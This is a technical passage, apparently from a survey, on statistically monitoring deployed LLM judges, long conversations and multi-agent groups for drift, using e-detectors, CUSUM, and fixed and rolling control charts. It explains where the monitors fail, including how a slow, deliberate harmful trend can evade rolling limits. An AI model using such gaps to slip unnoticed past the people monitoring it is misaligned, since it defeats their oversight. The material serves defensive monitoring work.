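The remedy is to grade new anchors from time to time, but each refresh needs a new baseline. If the judge has changed unnoticed, the new baseline will treat the changed judge as normal. An operator can guard against this by running the old anchors alongside the new ones for a while. The limit on false alarms also applies separately to each restart of the test. With twelve monthly restarts at a 10% limit, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year can reach 72% if the tests are independent.

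Some operators check the judge on fresh records instead. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that sends about 300 new explanations a week to at least three human raters, favouring recently added catalogue items. The service accepts the judge if its performance falls within a band set by how much the raters differ. The judge stayed within the band throughout a large online trial.

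Fresh samples reflect new content and new standards, but they require at least 900 ratings a week if every rater grades every item. Agreement could also drop because the new items are harder to grade. Widening the band when raters disagree accounts for this but makes a real change in the judge easier to miss.

Fresh labels can also correct the judge's average directly. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, in the documentation for the Python package glide, demonstrates this with a simulated assistant that has 100 conversations a week. A judge checks all of them for false statements, and people check 20. The difference between their results on those 20 is used to correct the judge's average, so a change in the judge shouldn't bias the corrected average.

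In the simulation without drift, the true rate of false statements was 28% and the alarm limit was 30%. Computing a new confidence interval each week led to four false alarms in 50 weeks, while a monitor designed for repeated looks raised none. In a second simulation, the rate rose gradually and passed 30% in week 18. The repeated-look monitor raised an alarm 20 weeks later, in week 38, when the rate had reached about 55%. The delay occurred because the monitor tests the average since launch, which includes the early weeks when the rate was below 30%. glide also set the lifetime false-alarm limit at 30%, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further.

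### Giving up the lifetime guarantee

A long quiet period can also delay detection by an e-process. In the example with factors of 4.8 and 0.8, the stake typically shrinks by about 12% per anchor while the judge is unchanged. After 100 such anchors, the stake is about 0.0000016, and a change to a 20% error rate then takes about 121 anchors to detect instead of 22. An adaptive bet loses less because it stays small while the judge is unchanged, but it may be slow to grow again after a long normal history. Li introduced every change after only 60 anchors, so the experiment doesn't show how much this matters after a year.

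Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by starting a new bet at every observation. One version of their **e-detector** adds up all the bets. If $L_n$ is the latest factor, the total is

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1)$$

where the 1 is the new stake. In the example, an error on the first anchor gives $M_1 = 4.8$, and a correct grade next gives $M_2 = 0.8 \times 5.8 = 4.64$. However long the judge has behaved normally, a bet that starts just after the change has no old losses to recover.

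This weakens the guarantee. The monitor will usually raise a false alarm eventually, but its average run length is at least $1/\alpha$. The operator stakes one unit per observation, so with fair bets the expected total after $n$ observations is at most $n$. Likewise, the expected total at the time of an alarm is at most the average number of observations made by then. Since the alarm requires a total of at least $1/\alpha$, that average must be at least $1/\alpha$ too. A CUSUM version keeps only the largest bet instead of the sum, so with the same threshold it can never alarm sooner. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when the operator can't work out a lower threshold for the CUSUM.

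An operator can keep the lifetime guarantee by making the stakes shrink, for example to 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, so that they never add up to more than 1. Later bets then need a larger gain to set off the alarm, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table gives the approximate number of anchors needed to detect a rise from 5% to 20% errors in the running example, ignoring overshoot:

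| Quiet anchors before the change | One bet, 5% lifetime limit | Shrinking stakes, 5% lifetime limit | E-detector, average run length of at least 1,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 27 | 51 |
| 100 | 121 | 90 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 124 | 51 |

With one anchor for every five records, the e-detector raises a false alarm at most once in 5,000 records on average. That may be acceptable if someone investigates each alarm by reading a few transcripts. If an alarm automatically rolls back the product, the lifetime limit on false alarms is probably worth the longer delay.

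### Forecasts and single agent runs

The same betting method can monitor a system that makes probabilistic forecasts. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which records where each outcome falls within its forecast. If a model forecasts a waiting time of 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 2 and the actual time is 12, the outcome is at the 84th percentile of a bell curve. The monitor ranks each new percentile among the earlier ones and bets, with shrinking stakes, that their distribution has changed. On 10,000 simulated streams with an abrupt change, it raised a false alarm in 3.8% and detected the change in all the others, after 77 observations on average. ADWIN, an older drift detector, needed 27 and had fewer false alarms in that test, but it has no lifetime guarantee. PITMonitor also alarms when forecasts improve, so an operator has to check the direction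 of the change.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing within a single agent run. A judge scores the run after each step, and the test computes the ratio of how likely the scores so far are in failed runs to how likely they are in successful ones. If these likelihoods were known exactly, the ratio would be a fair bet and Ville's inequality would give the threshold. In practice, a model fitted to labelled runs estimates the ratio, so the bet may be unfair. *E-valuator* therefore sets the threshold from the highest ratio reached in each run of a separate group of successful runs. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the method flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones, within its 40% limit on flagging successful runs. Using the judge's scores directly flagged 84% of failed runs, but also 60% of successful ones. With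 the paper's settings, a 5% limit would require at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold. The threshold depends on the judge's scores, so if the provider changes the judge, the operator has to collect new scores and set the threshold again.

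## Long conversations that decline before a baseline exists

A monitor that takes its baseline from the opening turns of a conversation needs those turns to be normal. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested detectors on 100-turn conversations in which accuracy collapsed within the first twenty turns, before any detector had a baseline. A monitor of single agent runs can instead set its threshold from earlier successful runs, as E-valuator does.

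### Accuracy with and without the transcript

At each turn, a model normally receives the whole transcript, including its own earlier replies. If one of those replies was wrong, later answers may build on it. Şenol's first study used 48 maths word problems in which the user reveals one piece of information per turn, for four to nine turns. Each model worked through every problem once with the full dialogue history and once with only the user's messages. Keeping the model's replies in the history lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's rate fell from 96% to 85%, but with so few problems that drop could be due to chance.

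The second study used 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory procedures and project milestones. Each message reported events, such as a delivery, and included a question about the result. A program computed the right answer. Three models had 30 conversations each. The difficulty stayed constant in 12 of each model's conversations and changed at scheduled turns in the other 18, to provide known changes for testing the detectors.

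Şenol ran every conversation in two arms. In one, the model saw the full transcript. In the other, the verified-state arm, it saw only the new message and the program's exact summary of the current state.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Verified state, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
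| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Accuracy collapsed even in conversations where every question was easy, so harder questions can't explain the collapse. In these conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the transcript and 82–86% with the summary. But the summary is shorter than the transcript, leaves out the model's replies and is always correct, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences raised accuracy. The models are also much weaker than the strongest available in 2026, and newer ones may stay accurate for longer.

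### Scores that barely move

Three of the six scores that Şenol computed don't require the operator to know the right answers: consistency (whether repeated answers to the same message agree), coherence (whether consecutive reasoning steps avoid contradiction) and stability (whether repeated replies use similar wording). The other three are accuracy, robustness to rewording, and efficiency.

Only GPT-4o-mini had complete data on repeated replies. Between the first five turns and the last twenty, its accuracy when given the full history fell from 61% to 8%. Stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and coherence fell from 0.54 to 0.47. Consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but long after most of the drop in accuracy. A model with the wrong stock count can repeat it in nearly the same words and reason from it without contradicting itself.

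### What the detectors found

Şenol ran five detectors, including CUSUM, mainly on averages of the last 20 scores. In a replay of the first study, the stream contained finished sessions, first those without the model's own replies and then those with them. Şenol set the thresholds at a 5% error level using 2,000 randomly reordered streams and checked them on 2,000 others. The best configuration had a detection rate of 6.7%, barely more than false alarms alone might produce.

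The second study was meant to set its thresholds using the constant-difficulty conversations, but with the full history these collapsed like the rest. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that kept alarms on these conversations to 5%. The other scores detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns. Accuracy alarms in constant-difficulty conversations counted as false, even though the answers had got worse and the alarms would have been useful to an operator who wanted to know about the collapse.

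The verified-state arm removes the collapse and leaves only the scheduled changes. Şenol developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence signalled in 11 of the 18 conversations with changes for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma, but it also signalled in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without changes. The main design also could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34 in some conversations.

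Şenol then tried a CUSUM on the raw scores, with turns 1–30 as the baseline, again in the verified-state arm:

| Model | Changes detected from accuracy | Changes detected from coherence | False alarms from coherence | Coherence alarmed first, when both alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 7 |

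Şenol designed this test after seeing the earlier results. That makes the new results weaker evidence, because a detector redesigned around known failures may fit those conversations and do worse on new ones. The thresholds also came from GPT-4o-mini, so the absence of false alarms on that model is not an independent check. With 12 constant-difficulty conversations, a single false alarm would exceed the 5% target.

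On Llama, the accuracy CUSUM raised false alarms in 3 of 12 conversations. If the true rate were 5%, three or more false alarms would occur about 2% of the time. Coherence, the score an operator could compute, missed most changes, and its alarms usually came too late to serve as a warning. The median coherence alarm came 27 turns after the accuracy alarm for Llama and 10 turns after it for Gemma.

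### How few observations distort the limits

Even a conversation that starts normally supplies little data for a baseline. For a chart that raises an alarm when a score is more than $c$ estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, give the true per-look false-alarm rate on normally distributed data as

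$$p = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c\hat\sigma + \hat\mu - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the estimates, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the true values, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With 25 observations, the mean is typically off by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the standard deviation by about 14%. If both are too low by that much, a three-sigma chart has an average run length of about 115 instead of 741. If both are too high, it is about 6,800, and the chart will be slow to detect a real fault.

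A CUSUM is sensitive to the same errors because it adds them up at every step. In Gandy and Kvaløy's simulations with 50 reference observations and a target average run length of 100, more than a fifth of the charts had an average run length below 50. *Nonparametric CUSUM Charts for Circular Data with Applications in Health Science* (Lombard, Hawkins and Potgieter, 2017) cites a realistic example in which estimating the variance made the average run length wrong by a factor of about 100.

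Recommended sample sizes vary with the chart. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) gives 100–125 observations as a standard guideline, and *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* cites a recommendation of at least 200 for counts of events. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) finds no rule that suits every chart. It cites one simulation study that recommended at least 300 observations for a chart of individual values and another that needed only about 40 after correcting the limits. Nearly all of these samples would be at least as long as Şenol's entire conversations.

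Gandy and Kvaløy correct for small samples by resampling. They draw many artificial reference sets from the real one, calculate how far each set's threshold is from the correct threshold for that set, and raise the real threshold enough to cover 90% of those errors. In their simulations, about 90% of the corrected charts reached the target average run length, and detection slowed only slightly. The correction assumes a clean reference set, so it can't fix a set that already contains a decline.

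### A baseline that includes the decline

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the full history shows what such a decline does. Suppose an operator can check every answer, scores it 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and takes turns 1–30 as the baseline. Using the averages in the first table, the baseline mean is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.61 + 15 \times 0.25 + 10 \times 0.09}{30} \approx 0.257$$

A right-or-wrong score with the baseline mean has a standard deviation of 0.437. From turn 31 the model is right 9% of the time, which is only 0.38 standard deviations below the baseline.

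A downward CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4 now rises by about 0.09 after each wrong answer and falls by up to 2.2 after each right one. It raises an alarm only after 46 wrong answers in a row. If answers are independent, that happens by turn 100 in about 4% of conversations.

With a baseline of 0.61, the rate in the first five turns, each wrong answer would add 0.75. Six in a row would set off the alarm, and the average delay would be about eight turns. The model's answers are equally bad in both cases, but they are harder to detect with the longer baseline, even though it should be more precise.

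### Charts that learn as they go

A **self-starting chart** does without a separate reference period. It compares each new value with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones, then updates both. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, give the calculation for the $n$-th value $X_n$:

$$W_n = \frac{X_n - \hat\mu_{n-1}}{\hat\sigma_{n-1}}, \qquad U_n = \Phi^{-1}\left(F_{n-2}\left(W_n\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\right)\right)$$

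Here $F_{n-2}(w)$ is the probability that a Student's t variable with $n-2$ degrees of freedom falls at or below $w$. Converting $W_n$ to $U_n$ in this way shrinks large deviations while the estimates are still rough. If the fifth value is three standard deviations above the mean of the first four, $U_5$ is only 1.78. The CUSUM then runs on the $U_n$.

If the data are independent and normally distributed, the $U_n$ are exactly standard normal and independent, so the average run length before a false alarm equals the textbook value. Other researchers objected that an unlucky set of first values still gives an individual chart a much shorter average run length. Lombard and Hawkins replied that the method requires a fresh warm-up after every restart, so the effects of lucky and unlucky first values average out.

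Each position applies to a different design for monitoring conversations. If every conversation supplies its own warm-up, the average describes the operator's false alarms over many conversations. If one reference set supplies the limits for all conversations, its errors affect them all in the same direction, so Gandy and Kvaløy's correction is more relevant.

A self-starting chart eventually absorbs a change, as does any baseline that follows the data, so Lombard and colleagues advise users to act as soon as the chart signals. The chart also detects a change faster when the clean period before it is longer. In their simulations of a chart for directions, a shift of 22.5 degrees took 82 observations to detect on average after 100 normal ones, but 39 after 200.

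A conversation that declines from the first turn has no stable period to use as a baseline. GPT-4o-mini's running average accuracy would be 0.34 after turn 20 and 0.14 by turn 100, falling towards its current accuracy of 0.09. Right-or-wrong scores are also far from normally distributed, so the exact guarantee would not hold. Rank-based CUSUMs don't assume normality, but they too need scores from before the decline to rank later ones against.

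### Pooling, outside references and resets

Pooling conversations gives a test more data at each turn. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy, from $p_0$ to $p_1$, that a single test on the average of $n$ independent answers can detect with 80% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate:

$$p_0 - p_1 = \frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt n}$$

If accuracy starts at 80%, the smallest drop detectable from the last 20 answers of one conversation is 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations lowers this to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. Checking repeatedly requires stricter thresholds. In simulations of the actual detectors, the smallest detectable drop was about 50 points with one conversation, 20 with six and 10 with 18. The scheduled changes in the data were between 10 and 30 points.

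On real data from the verified-state arm, an accuracy CUSUM on groups of six conversations detected all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. It also raised a false alarm in one of the four constant-difficulty groups. Four groups are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate. One model had no false alarms in its two groups, but its true rate could still be as high as 78%.

The operator's choice of baseline also matters. Comparing turn 50 with turn 50 of last month's conversations can reveal a new fault, but it makes the usual collapse look normal. Comparing late turns with the pooled opening turns would reveal the collapse, as long as users don't ask harder questions later. But accuracy may already be reduced in the opening turns. In Şenol's data, it was about 60% over turns 1–5, although four-fifths of the conversations began with questions chosen so that the model would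 get 75–92% of them right when asked one at a time.

To get a reference that does not rely on the conversation's own past, the operator can send the user's messages again without the model's replies, or with a checked summary, and compare the two answers. Each check requires an extra call, and a disagreement does not show which answer is right. The method also fails when the task depends on something the model wrote earlier, such as a draft that the user wants changed. In the first study, Şenol tested a simpler comparison that recorded whether the model was ready to answer without its earlier replies but still asked for more information with them. It detected the problem only after the model had fallen behind. Comparing the answers themselves remains untested.

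Historical data can also supply a starting point. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) describes predictive control charts that can combine earlier information with the new stream. For a conversation monitor, that information would have to come from conversations whose answers someone had checked.

Resetting the state removes the decline itself. In Şenol's second study, the verified summary kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher than the full history over 100 turns, and cut the prompt at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. Ledgers, inventories and schedules suit this approach because a program can store their state exactly. A summary that the model writes would probably do less well, because an error such as a wrong stock count would carry over into every later answer. The operator therefore needs to check the summary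 against the original records at each reset, and a self-starting chart needs a new warm-up afterwards.

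## Groups of agents that learn while they are monitored

A group of agents that exchange information may keep changing its answers over time, and many of the new answers will be better. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, monitored a simulated group of this kind with two control charts, one with fixed limits and one with limits that followed recent data.

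### Reducing a group to one number

At each time step, the monitor sends every agent the same questions, as with a probe set. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. If the monitor sends a question more than once, it averages the resulting lists. The distance between two agents' lists measures how differently they answer, and the distance between one agent's lists at two time steps measures how much that agent has changed.

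Multidimensional scaling turns these distances into a map, much as one could draw a map of a country from a table of distances between its cities. Each agent at each step becomes a point, and agents that give similar answers lie close together.

*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) introduced this map and used it to compare pairs of dates. Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents that answered as members of the US Congress, using each member's tweets up to a given date. The agents answered 100 questions on each of three topics (public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate) at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024. Their answers changed on all three topics, but public health was the only one where the largest changes were clearly concentrated in the first two years of COVID-19. In simulations, the test for a single agent had a false-alarm rate of 5–10%,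 against a target of 5%.

A test that compares the group at two dates counts any learning as a change. To follow the group continuously, Helm and colleagues measure the distance between its positions on the map for each pair of steps. They then use Isomap, a method related to multidimensional scaling, to give each step a single number. These numbers form the trajectory that the control chart monitors.

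Athreya, Lubberts and colleagues developed this second stage for communication networks in *Euclidean mirrors and dynamics in network time series* (2022) and applied it to a Microsoft email network with 32,277 accounts. The resulting curve moved smoothly until spring 2020, then changed abruptly when employees began to work from home. The shape of such a curve depends on the analyst's choices. *Euclidean mirrors and first-order changepoints in network time series* (2024) lists the number of dimensions and the measure of difference between networks among these choices, and adds that researchers need a better understanding of how Isomap affects the errors.

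### Fixed and rolling limits in the simulation

The simulated group had five agents running GPT-4o-mini, each with its own database of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers. The correct answers to the other ten had a 4% chance of changing at each step. Each agent started with a different fifth of the answers and had to learn the rest from the others. At each step, an agent chose another agent and asked it five questions.

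Helm and colleagues first compared two kinds of memory. Agents that kept their first answer to a question soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that stored new answers and favoured recent ones did much better. Both kinds were almost always right on the permanent questions. The group that the researchers monitored with the charts had the second kind of memory, and its answers had to keep changing to stay correct.

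Both charts set their limits at the mean of a reference period plus or minus three standard deviations. The fixed chart used steps 100 to 300 as its reference period. The trajectory later drifted below the lower limit, and the chart raised repeated alarms even though nothing was wrong. The rolling chart recalculated its limits at each step from the previous 200 steps, and the trajectory stayed mostly within them.

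This comparison shows only one trajectory, so it can't establish a false-alarm rate. For independent, normally distributed scores, Helm and colleagues' formula gives the rolling chart a rate of 0.31% per look with a window of 200 and 0.62% with a window of 30, compared with the textbook 0.27%. The rates are higher because the chart estimates its limits from so few readings.

The simulation is also simpler than a live system. All the agents use the same model, and each can talk to any other. For experiments with 100 repetitions, Helm and colleagues replaced the language model with a short program that returns stored answers, because running the model would have cost too much. In a direct comparison, the program's results looked similar to the model's, but the program can't reproduce a language model's unexpected behaviour.

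Fitting the map and the trajectory to the whole series at once is a more serious problem for live use, because the number for step 400 then depends partly on answers from later steps. A live monitor would have to fit the map to a reference period, hold it constant, and place new answers on it. Any fault during that period would distort both the map and the limits.

### Why rolling limits miss a steady trend

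Suppose a score gets worse by the same amount $b$ at every reading, without any noise. The previous $w$ values lie $b, 2b, \ldots, wb$ from the new one, so their mean is $b(w+1)/2$ away. The standard deviation of $w$ evenly spaced values is $b\sqrt{w(w+1)/12}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the score of the new value:

$$z = \frac{b(w+1)/2}{b\sqrt{w(w+1)/12}} = \sqrt{\frac{3(w+1)}{w}}$$

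The slope $b$ cancels, as the spike height did in the earlier calculation for equal outliers. The new value is 1.76 standard deviations from the mean with a window of 30 and 1.74 with a window of 200. A steady trend that fills the window therefore never crosses a three-sigma limit, however fast the score deteriorates.

Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ widens the limits further, so the expected score is even lower:

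$$\frac{b(w+1)/2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + b^2w(w+1)/12}}$$

Individual readings can still cross the limit by chance, and a trend can make this somewhat more likely. With a window of 200, however, the alarm rate peaks at only about 0.8% as the slope increases. It then falls on steeper slopes, eventually below the 0.31% rate for a score with no trend.

The table compares a trend with a sudden step of the same total size, ten standard deviations of the noise. It gives the expected number of alarms in 2,000 independent, normally distributed readings, with an exactly known baseline for the fixed chart:

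| Change in the average score | Rolling limits, $w = 200$ | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 |
| Steady trend over all 2,000 readings | 10 | 1,400 |
| Sudden step at the start | 24 | 2,000 |

The rolling chart alarms on nearly all of the first 15 or so readings after the step, which an operator could hardly miss. The ten alarms during the trend are spread over the whole period, and a healthy system would produce ten or more alarms about 10% of the time.

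A steep trend is easiest to detect when it begins, because the window still holds mostly normal readings. If the same total change takes 200 readings instead of 2,000, the rolling chart raises about six alarms during the first 120 readings and almost none afterward, so an operator who dismisses the early alarms may get no others.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) repeats the usual advice that short windows detect sudden drift better but may miss gradual change. A longer window helps with the slow trend in the table, raising the expected score from 0.08 with 30 readings to 0.48 with 200 and 1.64 with 2,000, but the expected score can't rise much above 1.73.

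Helm and colleagues find, both in simulation and by proof, that rolling limits can also miss harmful change that someone introduces slowly on purpose.

A CUSUM on the same rolling scores handles steady trends better than the three-sigma chart. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, it would alarm about every 40 readings during the slow trend in the table, compared with a textbook average of 930 when nothing is wrong. But legitimate learning at the same pace would trigger it just as often. Helm and colleagues also note that after a lasting step has filled the window, the CUSUM's new scores look normal again. They therefore conclude that the CUSUM doesn't solve the problem, although running it beside the three-sigma chart may catch some changes that one of them would miss.

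Another partial remedy, used in disease surveillance, is to leave a gap between the baseline and the value being tested. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes two versions of a method called EARS. One compares a new count with the previous seven, and the other skips the two counts just before the new one and uses the seven before those. On a noise-free linear trend, the gap raises the score from 1.85 to 2.78, still just below three.

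A gap of three readings would be enough for a window of seven, but a window of 30 needs a gap of 11, and a window of 200 needs 74. In the table's example, a gap of 74 would raise the expected number of alarms during the slow trend from ten to about 25. But the gap also makes the baseline older, so harmless drift causes more alarms too.

### What Helm and colleagues prove and what they conjecture

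Helm and colleagues set two requirements for a monitor. It should not raise more false alarms when agents learn from a genuine change in their environment, and it should detect harmful drift. They prove that fixed limits fail the first requirement and rolling limits fail the second. They conjecture that, under suitable conditions, no monitor can meet both requirements against every adversary.

The proof about rolling limits assumes that scores are independent and follow one distribution when nothing is wrong. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true in practice or in their simulation. The proof also relies on assumptions about how strongly harmful answers move the trajectory, and they do not derive these assumptions from the behaviour of real agents.

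They also say that each chart fails only one requirement, but this claim is less certain. If all five agents learn an important new fact in the same hour, their answers may jump to a new level. A rolling chart would alarm on this legitimate change just as it would on a sudden fault, so rolling limits meet the first requirement only when learning is gradual.

The conjecture is plausible for monitors that see only the score, because no calculation on the scores can distinguish learning from deterioration if both can produce the same sequence. Outside information could distinguish them, but only if it is evidence about whether the new answers are better or worse.

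Fixed probes do not provide that information. The 50 questions in the simulation were already a probe set, and the fixed chart still raised alarms when the agents learned. Unrelated questions, like Bridgeford and Helm's questions about candy, help distinguish a change on one topic from a general shift in how the agents write. They do not show which of two answers is right, and Bridgeford and Helm say their test cannot identify what caused a change.

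Trusted labels provide a standard that does not depend on the agents' own recent behaviour, so the argument about rolling limits does not apply to them. In the simulation, the 40 permanent questions had known answers, and agents that learned properly stayed close to 100% accuracy on them. An operator could set a fixed limit on that accuracy without getting alarms from legitimate learning. A monitor could therefore meet both requirements for those 40 questions.

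The ten changing questions are harder because someone has to keep their labels up to date. At 4% per step for each question, about four correct answers change every ten steps. *Agent Drift* (2026) points out that the right answer is often unavailable for agents. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) notes that a monitor of a model's errors can detect only drift that affects those errors. An agent could keep its accuracy on 40 labelled questions while getting worse at everything else. So labels reduce the range of behaviour the conjecture might apply to, but they probably don't refute it for a group with open-ended tasks.

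An outside reference can also hide a fault if the reference moves. *A Review and Critique of Auxiliary Information-Based Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) examines charts that adjust one measurement using a second, correlated one. In one example, a large shift in the first measurement began at the 26th sample, while the second shifted by just enough to cancel it. The chart had not raised an alarm by sample 200, although it would have done so within 3.3 samples on average if the second measurement had stayed stable.

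Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to remain for monitors that can read an agent's reasoning, tool calls or changes to its memory, but they call this an open question. Such records might show, for example, that an agent changed an answer after reading a source, but the operator would still have to judge whether the source was reliable.

### Running a fixed and a rolling chart together

An operator can run both charts on the same score, because they respond to different changes. If both begin to alarm at once, the score has probably jumped. If only the fixed chart alarms, the score has probably moved gradually since the reference period. If only the rolling chart alarms, the score may have jumped back towards its old level. For example, a score might drift up by two standard deviations before a fault makes it drop by four. It would then be two below the original mean, which is within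 the fixed limits, but four below the recent mean.

When nothing changes, the two charts together raise false alarms on at most about 0.6% of readings, or one in about 170. The actual rate is lower because one extreme reading often sets off both charts.

Legitimate learning causes many more alarms. After a gradual change of two standard deviations, 16% of readings fall outside the fixed limits, and after three, 50% do. For an hourly score, 50% is twelve alarms a day, all caused by the same change. The operator should therefore treat these alarms as one request to review the baseline and reserve the rolling chart for urgent alerts.

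Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including recalibration, an audit, human review, switching to a fallback and suspending a feature. Recalibration is appropriate only when someone has confirmed that the alarm was caused by learning.

### Capping how far a baseline may move

Capping how far the baseline can move combines the two charts into one. The baseline follows recent data until it has moved a set distance from the last version that a person checked. It then stops updating, and the monitor triggers a review.

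*Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) uses a related rule to estimate drift in a prediction model. The rule updates a slow average of the model's errors only while a faster average stays within a small margin of it. During a sustained drift, the slow average stops updating, so the gap between the two remains detectable. But if the drift is slow enough for the two averages to stay close, the baseline keeps moving, so the operator also needs to limit how far it can move in total.

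Medical laboratories face the same problem when they switch to a new batch of a chemical reagent. *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change* gives a common rule for accepting a batch. Control samples must stay within two standard deviations of the old batch's target, and patients' results must differ by less than 10% between the two batches. Five batches in a row could each raise results by 5% and meet the 10% limit, but together they would raise results by 28%.

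Small changes have added up in practice. *Calibration*, a paper on laboratory methods, cites a Norwegian study in which measured blood glucose rose over more than seven years, both in people with diabetes and in people presumed healthy, because differences between reagent batches went uncorrected. *Duplicate analysis method* describes a cheap check that can miss such a trend because it compares only successive runs, whereas control material with a long shelf life can reveal it. The equivalent for a group of agents is to compare every update with the last reviewed baseline rather than with the previous update.

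The number of reviews a cap triggers depends mainly on how fast the agents legitimately change. Suppose learning moves an hourly score by 0.005 standard deviations per reading, the same pace as the slow trend in the table. A cap of one standard deviation then triggers a review every 200 readings, or about 44 times a year. A team with 100 such scores would face about twelve reviews a day. Doubling the cap halves the number of reviews, but it also lets a harmful trend move the baseline twice as far before anyone checks it. The score moves further than the baseline, because the mean of the last 200 readings lags about 100 readings behind. At this pace, the score has moved 1.5 standard deviations by the time the baseline reaches a cap of one.

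Noise alone should rarely trigger a review. The mean of 200 independent readings has a standard error of 0.07 standard deviations, so a cap of one standard deviation is 14 standard errors away. Even if half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next, the standard error is only about 0.12. Short windows need more care. With 30 independent readings, the standard error is 0.18, so a cap of half a standard deviation is less than three standard errors away.

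If a sample of labelled answers shows that the new behaviour is sound, the reviewer can adopt a new baseline and restart the cap from there. If nobody has time for the review, the baseline stays frozen and the monitor becomes an ordinary fixed chart, which raises false alarms as the agents keep learning.
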